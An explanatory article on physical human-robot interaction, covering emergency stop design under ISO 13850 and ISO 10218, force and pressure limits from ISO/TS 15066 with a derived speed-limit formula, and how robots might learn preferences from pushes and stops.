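# Stopping and correcting robots by touch: emergency stops, force limits and physical feedback

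## What a robot can be told by touch

Physical human-robot interaction is the branch of robotics that studies contact between people and robots. The contact may be accidental, as when a robot arm hits a passer-by, or deliberate, as when a worker presses a stop button or takes hold of the arm and moves it. Engineers have mostly focused on preventing injury, so industrial robots have stop circuits, and those that work close to people also have limits on speed or force. In the past decade, a smaller group of researchers has studied whether a robot can also learn from a person's push what it should have been doing.

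A robot arm might be carrying a cup of coffee across a table, on a path that leads over an open laptop, while a person stands beside it. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) gave volunteers a similar task in *Physical Interaction as Communication*. The person can press a red stop button within reach. A limit on how hard the arm may press against a body protects them even if they are looking the other way. They can also push the arm aside by hand, clear of the laptop.

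### What a stop, a limit and a push convey

A person who presses the emergency stop signals only that they want the robot to stop what it is doing now. If the robot is carrying a cup of coffee, the cup may be too close to a laptop or moving too fast, or the person may want to drink the coffee. The robot can learn more from a push, which has a direction and a strength, but it still doesn't learn the reason. Someone who pushes the arm to the left may be protecting a laptop on the right or making room for their elbow.

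Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, made this difference exact. They treat every signal as a choice from a set of options, each of which stands for some motion of the robot. Write $C$ for the set, $c$ for the option the person took, $\psi(c)$ for the motion it stands for, and $r$ for the score that the person would give a motion. The probability of the choice is then

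$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c)))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c')))}$$

where $\beta$ expresses how reliably the person picks the best option. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they almost always choose the motion with the highest score. The robot's software does not know $r$, so it runs the formula backwards: given what the person did, which scores would have made that choice likely?

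For the stop button, $C$ has two members, pressing and not pressing. Pressing stands for the motion so far followed by standing still, and not pressing stands for the rest of the planned path. From a press, the software can infer only that standing still here scores better than going on. For a push, $C$ contains every displacement the person could have given the arm. The chosen displacement stands for a new path, the one closest to the old path that passes through the displaced point and keeps the same start and end. Because every possible push leaves the end of the path where it was, the software cannot learn from a push whether the cup is going to the right place.

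The score is usually the sum of a motion's features, each multiplied by a weight. A feature is a measurable property of the motion, such as its length, its height above the table or its distance from the laptop. A weight is a number that sets how much that feature counts. If an arm's software gives distance from the laptop a weight of zero, the arm will take the straight line over the keyboard, because that path has the best score. The arm learns from a push by changing the weights.

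In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared how much the signals convey in a small simulated decision problem. They drew many random sets of five signals of a single type and mapped which weights remained possible after each set. Emergency stops left the widest range of weights open. Corrections left a narrower range, and demonstrations, in which the person shows how to do the task, left the narrowest. With an unlimited supply of signals, stops still conveyed the least, but demonstrations were no longer ahead. No human took part, so the result concerns what the signals could convey at best. It may also understate how much a push conveys, because Larian and colleagues count a correction as one comparison, the new path against the old, whereas Jeon and colleagues compare the push with all the other pushes the person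 might have given.

The force limit falls outside this scheme because it works without anyone making a choice or sending a message, so it protects even a person who is asleep. However, it covers only contact, and an arm that empties a cup over a keyboard stays within every force limit. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly points out that a filter that checks physical constraints cannot work out that handing someone a knife is dangerous.

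### The policy and the safety controller

Engineers programmed the arm's path in older robots, but in many newer ones a learned policy, a controller trained from data, turns sensor readings into movements. A vision-language-action policy, or VLA, is a learned policy that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction ("put the cup by the window") and outputs movements. *Learning Physical Interaction* (2026), a survey of robot learning with touch and force sensing, describes how VLAs are usually built. A large model pretrained on images and text receives the camera views, the instruction and the positions of the robot's joints, and its output is converted into motor commands. VLAs are large; OpenVLA, a well-known one, has seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. They are also slow, so they typically compute a chunk of several future movements at once, and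 *VLPSA* (2026) notes that these chunks arrive less often than the motors need fresh commands.

The second layer is a safety controller, a separate computer or circuit, built to a stated reliability, that can stop the robot whatever its main software does. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at Siemens, divides a safety stop into detection, evaluation and reaction. A device detects that someone has pressed the button or broken a light beam, a fail-safe controller evaluates the signal, and the machine reacts, in the classic case by losing power. Engineers calculate a failure rate for each step from data on its components. In a Siemens factory design that the paper uses as a benchmark, the evaluation step has $5 \times 10^{-9}$ dangerous failures per hour, or one in roughly 23,000 years of continuous running.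 This puts it at performance level e, the highest on a scale from a to e.

Nobody can do that calculation for a VLA. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) attributes this to entanglement. In an end-to-end policy, the same huge network handles vision, language and safety-critical decisions, and current tools cannot verify such a network. Yet most of the network is irrelevant to predicting collisions. A robot may need to interpret an image and a sentence to decide which object to approach, but it needs only a few distance readings to decide whether moving forward would hit something. A small module that takes only those readings as input could be formally verified. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mismatch in terms of safety standards, which require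 deterministic behaviour, whereas AI perception produces probabilities.

Some researchers would rather train safe behaviour into the policy itself. Kim and colleagues grant that this improves typical behaviour, but object that it leaves nothing to stop a bad decision from reaching the motors and that training data rarely contain the catastrophes that matter most. Their position paper reports no experiment on this, but the argument seems right from a certifier's point of view, because a firm can retrain its policy every week if the part that stops the arm stays the same. Agility Robotics reasons similarly. In *Built for the Real World*, the company explains that it put a dedicated industrial computer inside its humanoid, Digit, to step in if the main control system had a software bug or made a bad decision.

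The layers can share hardware as long as a fault in one cannot disable the other. Texas Instruments (2022), which sells the chips, describes the traditional arrangement as two safety controllers beside the processor that runs the application, then describes designs that integrate them.

This independence limits the information a safety controller has. One wired to a button and a light beam cannot detect a laptop. Several groups are trying to build a layer between the two, usually called a safety filter. The filter in *VLPSA* adjusts a VLA's movements so that neither the robot's body nor the object in its grip hits anything, and the VLA needs no retraining. The filter in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) accepts a constraint written as a sentence. A learned critic estimates whether the next movement would violate the constraint, and if so the filter hands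 control to a fallback policy. One could imagine giving such a filter the rule "keep drinks away from computers", but the filter is itself a learned network, so it raises the same verification problem. Huang and colleagues use a language model more sparingly, to translate written safety rules into conditions that a program can check, and run the checks on two parallel channels. They present their prototype as a path towards performance level d and do not claim that it is certified.

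### How an arm registers a push

A stop button is an electrical contact, so its signal needs little interpretation. Software detects a push only as a disturbance in some measurement, so the choice of sensor limits what a person can communicate by touch.

The cheapest way for a robot arm to detect touch is to measure the current in its motors. A motor draws more current when it has to produce more torque, the turning force at a joint, so an arm that draws more than its planned movement requires has probably met something. Friction in the gears makes this estimate less accurate. Some collaborative robots, which are built to work beside people, have torque sensors in the joints that give a more accurate reading. With either method, the software must first subtract the torque that the arm's own motion accounts for. *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025), a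 paper on legged robots, describes one way to do this. The program computes the robot's momentum, $P = M(q)\dot{q}$, where $q$ stands for the joint positions, $\dot{q}$ for their velocities and $M$ for the way the robot's mass is distributed. It then compares this with the momentum it predicts for a robot that nothing is touching. The difference stays near zero until something touches the robot, and the program registers a contact when the difference passes a threshold. A lower threshold detects gentle corrections that a higher one would miss, but it also registers some touches that never happened.

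Joint sensors are poor at locating a touch because different forces at different points can produce the same torque. A force of 10 newtons applied 40 centimetres from a joint produces the same torque as 20 newtons at 20 centimetres. Readings from more joints help, but they are not always enough to find the location. The same paper gives the example of two joints moving in a plane, where the contact has three unknowns (two components of force and a position) and the sensors return only two numbers.

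A force sensor at the wrist measures pushes and twists on the hand and whatever it holds, but does not detect a push on the elbow. To sense contact anywhere on its body, the robot needs a skin of tactile sensors. *Enhancing Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) cites skins that cover an entire robot at high resolution, though its own experiment tries to recognise digits from the joint torque sensors alone. This is an exception to what the cup scene suggests, because touch can carry symbols if both sides have agreed on a code, although it then becomes a slow form of writing.

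None of these sensors measures intention. A stumble against the arm and a deliberate shove can produce the same reading. Even a deliberate push can include movements the person didn't intend; Losey and colleagues point out that someone pulling the cup down towards the table may also tilt it. The designer also has to decide whether a contact should trigger a protective stop, which is a stop set off by a safeguard rather than a person, or count as a correction for the policy to follow. An arm that stops at every touch is very safe but cannot learn from a push.

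### Correction, training and oversight

Suppose a robot is carrying a cup over a laptop and a person pushes its arm aside. On most robots built for contact, the arm drifts back when the person lets go. The usual method, impedance control, makes the arm behave as if springs and dampers tied it to its planned path, so it gives way to a push without changing the plan. The push corrects one motion, and only while it lasts, so the robot will carry the next cup over the laptop too. Stopping the arm has the same limitation. In the work cell that Ding and colleagues built, a stopped robot may not move again until an operator acknowledges the stop at a panel, and it then runs the same program as before.

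Training means changing the robot's later behaviour. Jeon and colleagues argue that pushing the robot and switching it off should both count as training, because a push is evidence of what the person prefers in general, and switching it off in a panic shows that whatever it was about to do deserves a very low score. To use that evidence, the software has to turn the touch into new weights or new data for the policy. If the software's model of the person is mistaken, the robot may end up with a worse scoring rule than a designer would have written by hand. Jeon and colleagues also observe that a robot that adapts to its user takes control away from its designer, which may suit a home robot but would be a poor idea in an autonomous car.

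Oversight depends on people being able to intervene and keeping that ability, not on how much information their signals convey. A stop button can provide oversight even if the robot learns nothing from it, because its circuit bypasses the policy and can still work when the policy fails. A spoken "stop" normally reaches a VLA as an instruction, so the faulty policy itself has to carry it out. An engineer could connect a speech recogniser to the safety controller instead, but would then have to show that the recogniser fails as rarely as a switch.

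For training, however, verbal instructions are more useful than touch. "Keep drinks away from computers" applies to every laptop on every table, while a push moves one cup away from one laptop, and the software has to infer the reason.

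## The emergency stop on a factory robot arm

The red stop button on a factory robot has to work even when the robot's software has crashed and one part of the stop circuit has failed. The main rules for it are in ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard ISO 13850. The standard defines an emergency stop as a function that a single human action triggers to avert or reduce danger to people, the machine or the work in progress. It must always be available and override everything else the machine is doing, but it must not interfere with other protective functions, such as those that release a trapped person or put out a fire.

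Under ISO 13850, a worker should be able to press the emergency stop without first considering how it will affect the machine. Someone who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a gripper has no time to wonder whether stopping the arm will drop a load or ruin a batch, so the designer has to work out these effects in advance. For example, a magnetic clamp holding a heavy part may need to stay powered after the motors are cut off.

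### The button

The button must be red, on a yellow background where practicable, and neither should carry text or symbols. IDEC's *ISO13850*, a guide by a company that makes these switches, explains that workers on one line may not share a language, and that hesitating over a label delays pressing the button. A hand-operated button should be between 0.6 and 1.7 metres above the floor. Every control station needs one unless the risk assessment shows otherwise, and the assessment may require more at entrances, at loading points and wherever people reach into the machine. The operator and anyone else who might need the button must be able to reach it directly.

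Making an emergency stop button easy to hit also makes accidental presses more likely. Under ISO 13850, designers should prevent these mainly by keeping the button away from busy walkways. They may put a protective collar around it only if nothing else is practicable, since a collar can get in the way of someone trying to press the button quickly.

Programmers steer a robot with a teach pendant, a handheld control box that has its own emergency stop. They can unplug some pendants and carry them from one robot to another, but the red stop button doesn't work while the pendant is unplugged. ISO 13850 therefore requires at least one button on the machine that always works. It also requires some way of telling live buttons from dead ones, such as a light inside the live button, a cover over the dead one, or a proper place to store the pendant. Some pendants had grey stop buttons instead of red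 ones, according to DGUV's *Industrial robots* (2015), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, but the robot safety standard does not permit them.

### From the button to the brakes

The robot can move only while current flows through the emergency stop button's contacts. Pressing the button opens the circuit and stops the robot, as does a cut wire or a pulled plug. Unplugging a pendant would therefore halt the entire system, so installers need a bypass for the few minutes it takes to swap pendants. DGUV recommends a timer on the bypass because its push button can stick and workers may lock it down for convenience.

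Contacts can weld together when too much current passes through them. iTeh's *Safety of machinery*, a summary of the 2006 edition of ISO 13850, lists direct opening action as the remedy, in which the button's movement forces the contacts apart without relying on a spring. ISO (2006) also made mechanical latching compulsory, so that the button stays down after the hand has left it and keeps the circuit open without electronics.

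A short circuit between the wires is harder to deal with, because current could then keep flowing with the button fully down. The button therefore usually opens two sets of contacts, each with its own pair of wires, called a channel. Both channels run to a safety relay, a small device that only monitors such circuits, or to a safety controller that handles several safety functions. Either channel alone can stop the robot. If one opens and the other does not, the relay stops the robot and blocks a restart, since the mismatch means something has broken.

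The relay controls contactors, heavy-duty switches that carry the current to the motors. Contactors can also weld shut, so designers commonly put two in series, and a feedback line signals to the relay whether both have opened. The last parts in the chain are the brakes. In a typical arm, springs push the brake in each joint closed, and an electromagnet holds it open while the arm is working. When the power goes off, the magnet releases the brake and the springs clamp it shut, so the arm cannot coast or sag under its own weight.

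Engineers call the principle behind this duplication single-fault safety. In the American version, as described by the workplace safety magazine ISHN, a single fault must not disable the safety function, and the system must detect the fault before anyone next needs that function. The system must then stay in a safe state until someone repairs the fault, and it must be able to detect any reasonably foreseeable fault. Detection matters as much as duplication because a circuit with one failed channel still stops the arm. Without a check, nobody would notice the damage until the other channel failed too. A forklift that crushes the cable can still damage both channels at once, and the robot standard that DGUV describes required systems to detect only some faults.

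After a press, the arm must stay stopped, whatever start commands it receives, until someone deliberately releases the latch, usually by twisting or pulling the button. Releasing the latch must not start the arm. The operator has to use a separate control for that, because the person at the button may not be able to see everyone in the robot's work area, such as a colleague leaning in to free a jammed part. According to iTeh, people can reset the stop only where someone pressed it, which brings them back to where someone noticed the trouble. The machine's instructions must also tell them to find out why the button was pressed before they release it.

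IDEC recommends buttons that accept padlocks, so that each person who enters a danger zone can lock the button down and carry the key. Someone who does not know that people are inside then cannot reset it. Locking the button does not replace disconnecting the power, because a note in ISO 13850 rules out using the emergency stop to prevent unexpected start-up. DGUV similarly reserves the term "emergency-off" for isolating a machine from its electricity supply.

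### Stop categories

An arm can stop with or without using its motors. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories.

| Stop category | What happens to the arm | As an emergency stop | As a protective stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Motor power goes off at once and the brakes stop the arm | Allowed | Allowed |
| 1 | The motors bring the arm to a controlled halt, then their power goes off | Allowed | Allowed |
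| 2 | The motors bring the arm to a controlled halt and stay powered | Not allowed | Allowed if a safety function monitors the standstill |

In category 0, the mechanical brakes have to absorb all of the arm's motion. DGUV points out that this wears them down, making later stops less safe. In category 1, the motors stop the arm and the brakes only have to hold it afterwards. This relies on drive electronics that are not normally suitable for safety functions. If they fail during the stop, the arm may coast or even speed up. DGUV considers this unlikely, because the same electronics run the arm all day and a defect would usually have shown up already. A reliable timer cuts the power after a set interval even if the electronics have failed. Newer controllers also check that the arm is slowing down as it should.

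The choice between categories 0 and 1 depends on a risk assessment of the machine, according to JVL's *Emergency stop considerations*, a page from a motor maker's manual. Category 2 would leave the motors powered next to a person who has just signalled danger. It is more convenient because the arm stays on its planned path while it slows down and can continue from there, according to Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*. A walking robot would fall over in a category 0 stop, which suits only machines that are stable without power.

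### Emergency, protective and normal stops

A door switch or a light curtain, which is a row of beams across an opening, often triggers a protective stop. The arm halts when someone opens the door or breaks a beam, and work can resume once that person has left. On arms from Universal Robots, the protective stop is category 2 and can end automatically or after a manual reset, while the emergency stop is category 1.

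ISO 13850 treats the emergency stop as a complementary measure and forbids designers to use it as a substitute for safeguards. According to DGUV, designers usually start by trying to remove a hazard, for example by moving parts further away from people. They then put fences, interlocked doors or light curtains around any remaining danger, and rely on warnings and instructions only after that. The emergency stop is there in case these measures fail.

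Neither of these stops is meant for everyday use, such as at the end of a shift, so the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the two-part safety standard for industrial robots, sets out a normal stop. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by a member of the ISO robotics committee, explains that the standard includes it because European machinery law already required a control for ordinary stops and because a dedicated one should reduce misuse of the emergency stop. The normal stop must also be safe. For example, it must not make the gripper release what it is holding.

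The misuse is understandable because the red button is close by and always works. But it wears out equipment that people will need in an emergency. Repeated category 0 stops wear down the brakes, and MiR's *Emergency stop*, a page from a mobile robot manual, warns that a button may fail if it is used too often. Routine presses would also give misleading data to software of the kind Jeon and colleagues propose, which learns from the button. If half the presses on a line are for lunch breaks, a press is weak evidence that the robot was about to do something bad.

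### How reliable the stop has to be

A safety function fails dangerously if it does not work when someone needs it. The standard ISO 13849-1 defines performance levels, graded from a to e, that limit how often this may happen. Level c means one to three dangerous failures per million hours, level d means 0.1 to 1, and level e means 0.01 to 0.1. Designers choose a level by considering how serious an injury could be, how often people are exposed to the danger and whether they could avoid it. If a robot could cause a lasting injury and people are often near it but have a chance to get out of its way, the safety function needs level d.

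ISO 13850 requires an emergency stop to reach at least performance level c. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required level d for safety functions in general, which in most cases meant two channels. IBF Solutions reports that the 2025 edition has largely dropped this blanket rule. Part 2 now lists almost every safety function that a robot installation might have and gives each a default level. The default is c for the emergency stop and d for the protective stop, the enabling switch and the limit on reduced speed. To depart from a default, a designer must carry out a more comprehensive risk assessment.

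The red button is probably allowed to be less reliable than the light curtain because people depend on the curtain every time they walk in, but on the button only when something else has gone wrong. Many manufacturers exceed the minimum anyway. Universal Robots has its emergency and protective stops certified at level d. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* puts the emergency stop at level e, with $2.87 \times 10^{-8}$ dangerous failures per hour, or one in about 4,000 years of continuous running. The protective stop on the same robots is at level d, with one dangerous failure in about 290 years. These rates cover only equipment failures, not the chance that nobody presses the button, which is surely much higher.

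### What else changed in 2025

The revision of ISO 10218 took nearly eight years, and The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) describes its main aim as spelling out safety requirements that earlier editions had only implied. Part 2 is about three times as long as before. Sources disagree on whether its annex of default levels for safety function performance is binding. IBF Solutions calls the annex informative, which would make it guidance, but the table of contents in BSI's *Robotics* (2025), the British edition of Part 2, marks it as normative, and so as part of the requirements.

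ISO's *Robotics* (2025), Part 1 of the standard, divides industrial robots into two classes. Class I robots are too weak to pose a significant hazard, and according to IBF Solutions they usually have to meet level b. All other industrial robots, the vast majority, belong to Class II. The class depends on the robot's mass, top speed and maximum force, according to IDEC's *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026). Part 1 includes a test to measure that force. Part 2 absorbed the rules for robots that may touch people, including limits on force and pressure.

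Both parts now include requirements for cybersecurity where it affects safety. A hacker can do little to a button wired to a relay, but many newer robots have safety controllers with adjustable settings. Someone who raised a speed limit over a network could remove a protection without going near the robot.

The standard still applies only to industry. ÚNMS SR's *Robotics* (2025), the Slovak edition of Part 1, describes its setting as workplaces closed to the public, where the people near the robot are working adults. It does not cover household robots, medical robots or service robots in places open to the public.

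### The enabling switch

Fences and light curtains cannot protect a programmer who has to stand inside them. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual for American workplace inspectors, warns that programmers of large, complex systems can activate the wrong function while inside the robot's working area. During this work, the arm normally moves at no more than 250 millimetres per second, and it moves only while the programmer holds an enabling switch, typically built into the pendant.

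The switch has three positions. It lets the robot move only while it is pressed halfway, and stops the robot if the person holding it lets go or squeezes hard. DGUV calls the hard squeeze the "panic position". When an arm suddenly lurches towards them, some people drop what they are holding and others clench their fists. Older switches had only two positions and stopped the robot only when the person let go. DGUV reports that only the three-position type is allowed on industrial robots built since February 2007.

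When a clenched hand relaxes, the enabling switch passes back through its middle position. This must not re-enable motion, because the arm could then start again while the programmer was still recovering from the fright. Squeezing the switch to the middle must not be enough to start the arm either; the programmer also has to hold down a separate control that commands the motion. DGUV points out that this second control does not have to be fail-safe, so if it develops a fault, the arm could move as soon as someone squeezes the enabling switch. It advises employers to mention this in training.

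The enabling switch can stop the robot without anyone deciding to stop it, unlike the red button. A programmer who faints, trips or panics will probably let go of the switch or clench it without thinking. Holding it halfway for a long time is tiring, and DGUV acknowledges that the two-position type can be easier on the hand. The switch responds only to the person holding it, so anyone else who has to be inside the fence needs their own protection, such as an additional enabling switch.

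### How far the arm travels before it stops

The distance a tool covers after something goes wrong depends on its speed, on the delay before braking begins and on the braking itself. Write $v$ for the speed, $t_r$ for the delay and $t_b$ for the braking time. The tool moves at full speed during the delay. If it then slows at a constant rate, its average speed while braking is half of $v$, so the distance is

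$$d = v\,t_r + \tfrac{1}{2}\,v\,t_b$$

Suppose a tool moves at 1 metre per second, a person needs 1.5 seconds to notice the danger and press the button, and braking takes 0.3 seconds. The tool travels 1.5 metres before it begins to slow and another 0.15 metres while braking, or 1.65 metres in all. If a sensor triggers the stop after 0.1 seconds instead, the tool travels 0.1 metres before it begins to slow and 0.25 metres in all.

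In this invented example, the human delay accounts for more than nine tenths of the distance. Brakes that worked twice as fast would save only 7.5 centimetres. Slowing the arm helps far more. At the programming speed of 250 millimetres per second, the tool would travel about 0.4 metres before a person could stop it with the button. DGUV says an arm at this speed can generally only bump into someone, but it advises even lower speeds where the arm could crush a hand against a fixed object.

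The detection distance must also allow for the person's movement. Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.64 metres in the 0.4 seconds the stop takes. If the person and the tool are moving straight towards each other, the sensor has to detect the person when they are at least 0.89 metres apart. Stopping distances also vary with the load and how far the arm is extended. Manufacturers publish figures for each model, but DGUV treats these as standard values that have to be checked on the finished installation.

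### What a button can prevent

An emergency stop button helps when a danger develops slowly enough for someone to notice, or when an arm keeps pushing after it has hit someone. It does little to prevent the first blow from a fast arm that is already close, and it cannot stop a part that flies out of a broken gripper, a hazard that OSHA's manual also lists.

An accident at Tesla's factory in Austin, Texas, in 2021 shows the second use. *A Tesla factory robot reportedly attacked a worker and left them bleeding* (Ivanova, 2023), a Fortune article, relays an account that the news site The Information obtained from two unnamed witnesses. An engineer had started to work on three robots without realising that only two of them were off. The third pinned him against a surface and pushed its claws into his body, drawing blood from his back and arm. A colleague pressed an emergency stop, and the engineer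 then got free and fell down a scrap metal chute. Tesla did not respond to Fortune's questions, but it had reported to the county that a robot had given a worker a cut or open wound.

If the account is right, the emergency stop button halted the robot too late to prevent the injury, and only because someone else was there to press it. An engineer working alone might not have been able to reach a button. Brakes that lock a stopped arm in place can also keep a person trapped in its grip. Rescuers may then need to move the arm without drive power, which a clause in ISO 10218 covers. The original mistake was to start work on a robot that still had power, and under ISO 13850 an emergency stop is not a means of preventing unexpected start-up.

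Accident statistics suggest that many of the worst accidents happen in this kind of situation. Ivanova cites a study by a researcher at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that counted 41 worker deaths in robot-related incidents in the United States over 15 years, most of them while someone was maintaining a robot. In Germany, DGUV recorded between 3 and 15 serious accidents a year on robots and similar handling machines from 2005 to 2012, while the number of installed robot systems grew from 126,000 to about 162,000. Neither Ivanova's summary nor the German figures show how often people had no stop button, could not reach one or pressed it too late, so we cannot use them to estimate how many injuries better buttons would have prevented. But the large share of deaths during maintenance suggests that disconnecting the power before anyone goes near the arm would save more lives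 than adding buttons.

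## Force and pressure limits for robots that may touch people

A stop button does little to protect someone from the first blow of a robot arm that is already close to them. With power and force limiting, engineers design and slow the robot so that, if it hits a person, the force and pressure stay below set limits. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) explains that such a robot can work without fences or light curtains, so people may reach across its path.

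ISO set force and pressure limits for each part of the body in 2016, in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. It described four ways for people and industrial robots to share a space. The robot can stand still while someone is near, slow down as they approach, or move only when they guide it by hand. The fourth way, power and force limiting, is the only one that allows for a collision.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 absorbed most of this specification. In Part 2, ISO (2025) dropped the term "collaborative robot" because only a whole application, including the tool, the workpiece and the task, can be shown to be safe for contact. An arm that meets the limits with an empty gripper may exceed them when the gripper holds a screwdriver. The limits are in Annex M, which ISO labels informative, so they are guidance. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, a review of these limits by Zanella, Califano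 and Stramigioli (2026), reports that the 2025 edition adopted them unchanged.

### Trapped or knocked aside

A robot arm may trap a hand against a table or knock it aside. Engineers call trapping quasi-static contact and knocking transient contact, which lasts less than half a second under ISO/TS 15066. Tissue tolerates more force for a moment than under steady pressure, so the limits for transient contact are double those for quasi-static contact, except on the skull, forehead and face, where they are no higher.

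The table gives values for seven body regions. The trapping limits, stiffnesses and masses come from the specification, as reproduced in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023). Ten newtons (N) is roughly the weight of a litre of water. The last column applies a formula, derived below, to an arm with an effective mass of 12 kilograms.

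| Body region | Limit when trapped (N) | Limit for a brief blow (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) | Top speed for a brief blow (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | 65 | 75 | 4.4 | 0.13 |
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 130 | 150 | 4.4 | 0.19 |
| Chest | 140 | 280 | 25 | 40 | 0.58 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 220 | 10 | 40 | 0.72 |
| Lower arms and wrists | 160 | 320 | 40 | 2 | 1.22 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 280 | 75 | 0.6 | 1.35 |
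| Thighs and knees | 220 | 440 | 50 | 75 | 0.61 |

Each region also has a pressure limit, because the same force does more harm when it acts on a smaller area. A push of 140 N exerts 7 N per square centimetre through 20 square centimetres of padding, but 140 N per square centimetre through a bracket corner with an area of one square centimetre. IBF Solutions explains that pressure limits matter most for sharp-edged tools and workpieces, and force limits for broad or padded surfaces. When the pressure limit is the stricter one, doubling the contact area doubles the permitted force, so a rounded gripper can move faster than an angular one.

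The table separates trapping from knocking, but some contacts have features of both. For example, a robot arm may pin someone's hand to a workbench, detect the contact and pull back within a fraction of a second. The hand cannot move away, as in trapping, but the contact is brief, as in a knock. In a 2022 paper titled *ISO/TS 15066*, Kirschner and colleagues found that the specification defines quasi-static contact in two ways, and that this case can count as either trapping or knocking. Two engineers assessing the same robot could therefore arrive at limits that differ by a factor of two.

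### From a force limit to a speed limit

A robot arm's software can limit the force of a possible collision by capping the arm's speed. To find the cap, engineers model the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The masses are the effective mass of the robot, $m_R$, and the effective mass of the body part, $m_H$. They are called "effective" because only part of the arm and part of the person are involved in the collision. The spring represents the tissue, and its stiffness $k$ is the force needed to compress it by one unit of distance.

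The robot arrives at speed $v$ and the person is standing still. The spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed, $v_*$. Momentum is conserved, so

$$m_R v = (m_R + m_H)\,v_*$$

Together the two masses now have less kinetic energy than the robot had before the blow. The difference is

$$\Delta K = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu v^2, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_R m_H}{m_R + m_H}$$

where $\mu$ is called the reduced mass. At this moment, the missing energy is all in the compressed tissue. A spring that pushes back with force $F$ stores $F^2/2k$, so setting the two equal and putting in the permitted force $F_{\max}$ gives the speed limit:

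$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}$$

For a brief blow to the chest, $F_{\max}$ is 280 N, $k$ is 25 N/mm (25,000 newtons per metre) and $m_H$ is 40 kilograms. If the robot's effective mass is 12 kilograms, then $\mu = 480/52 \approx 9.2$ kilograms and

$$v_{\max} = \frac{280}{\sqrt{9.2 \times 25{,}000}} \approx 0.58 \text{ metres per second}$$

At that speed the arm would press about 11 millimetres into the chest. A slow walk is faster than that, and $v$ is the speed of the arm relative to the person, so someone who walks into a motionless arm at 1.6 metres per second exceeds the limit whatever the robot's settings.

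Zanella and colleagues point out that the calculation ends when the tissue is most compressed. If the robot and the person bounced apart, they would do so after the peak force, so the bounce would not change the speed limit. Some accounts, including the specification's own, nevertheless assume that there is no bounce.

#### The robot's mass

The rule of thumb in ISO/TS 15066 is that a robot's effective mass equals half the mass of its moving parts plus the mass of its load. An arm with 20 kilograms of moving parts and a 2-kilogram load therefore counts as 12 kilograms. The true value depends on how the arm is bent and which way it is moving. Zanella and colleagues cite experiments in which the rule often overstated the mass, which made the robot needlessly slow, but they warn that in some positions it can understate the mass and so permit a dangerous speed.

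Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose using software to reduce the arm's effective mass. Their controller makes the arm give way to a push as if it were lighter, which in simulation let it move faster within the same limits. The person's protection would depend on the controller working correctly during the impact, so the controller would have to meet the reliability requirements for a safety function.

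#### A hand against a table

A free hand weighs little and moves aside when hit, so the table allows a speed of 1.35 metres per second. A trapped hand cannot move aside, so Zanella and colleagues argue that the formula should treat $m_H$ as infinite, which makes $\mu$ equal to the robot's mass. For the 12-kilogram arm and the 140 N limit, this would lower the top speed to 0.15 metres per second. The specification lowers the permitted force for a trapped hand but keeps the hand's mass at 0.6 kilograms, which gives 0.68 metres per second, more than four times as fast.

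This looks like a gap in the standard. Workers put their hands near a robot's tool more often than any other part of the body, and factories are full of tables and fixtures. An engineer who uses the formula as printed would give workers the least protection in one of the most likely accidents. Measuring the blow on the finished installation, as described below, should catch the error.

#### When the robot cannot tell what it will hit

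Zanella and colleagues calculated speed limits for the Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm with an effective mass of about 5.5 kilograms by the rule of thumb. The arm could average about 1.5 metres per second if its software used the effective mass in each position and could rule out hitting anything but the chest of a person who was free to move away. The limit fell to 0.15 metres per second if the arm might hit a face, and to 0.10 if the face might also be trapped.

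Most factories use the lower speed limits because the cameras and software that could track each part of a worker's body are expensive and not yet reliable enough, and because small firms prefer a simple installation. A cheaper improvement is to combine two of the methods in the specification. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes systems that let the arm move fast while people are far away and apply the contact limits only when someone comes near.

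The same paper reports that the final draft of the 2025 edition also contains a reduced-speed mode, in which any contact below 0.25 metres per second counts as safe. By the formula, however, a 12-kilogram arm at that speed would hit a face with about 120 N, nearly twice the table's limit for the face.

### The volunteers behind the numbers

The limits in ISO/TS 15066 mark the point at which pressure starts to hurt. The pressure limits are based on a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed a small angular plunger against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until each person reported pain. The force limits came from a search of earlier literature by the German accident insurers. Their *Medical/biomechanical requirements* calls these limits initial reference values. Nobody had tested on volunteers whether the limits for brief blows were right.

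The insurers then paid for that test. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) tested 112 people at 28 points on the body at the Fraunhofer IFF, a research institute in Magdeburg, and reported the results in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*. They left out the neck muscle because doctors feared that a blow there could affect nearby nerves.

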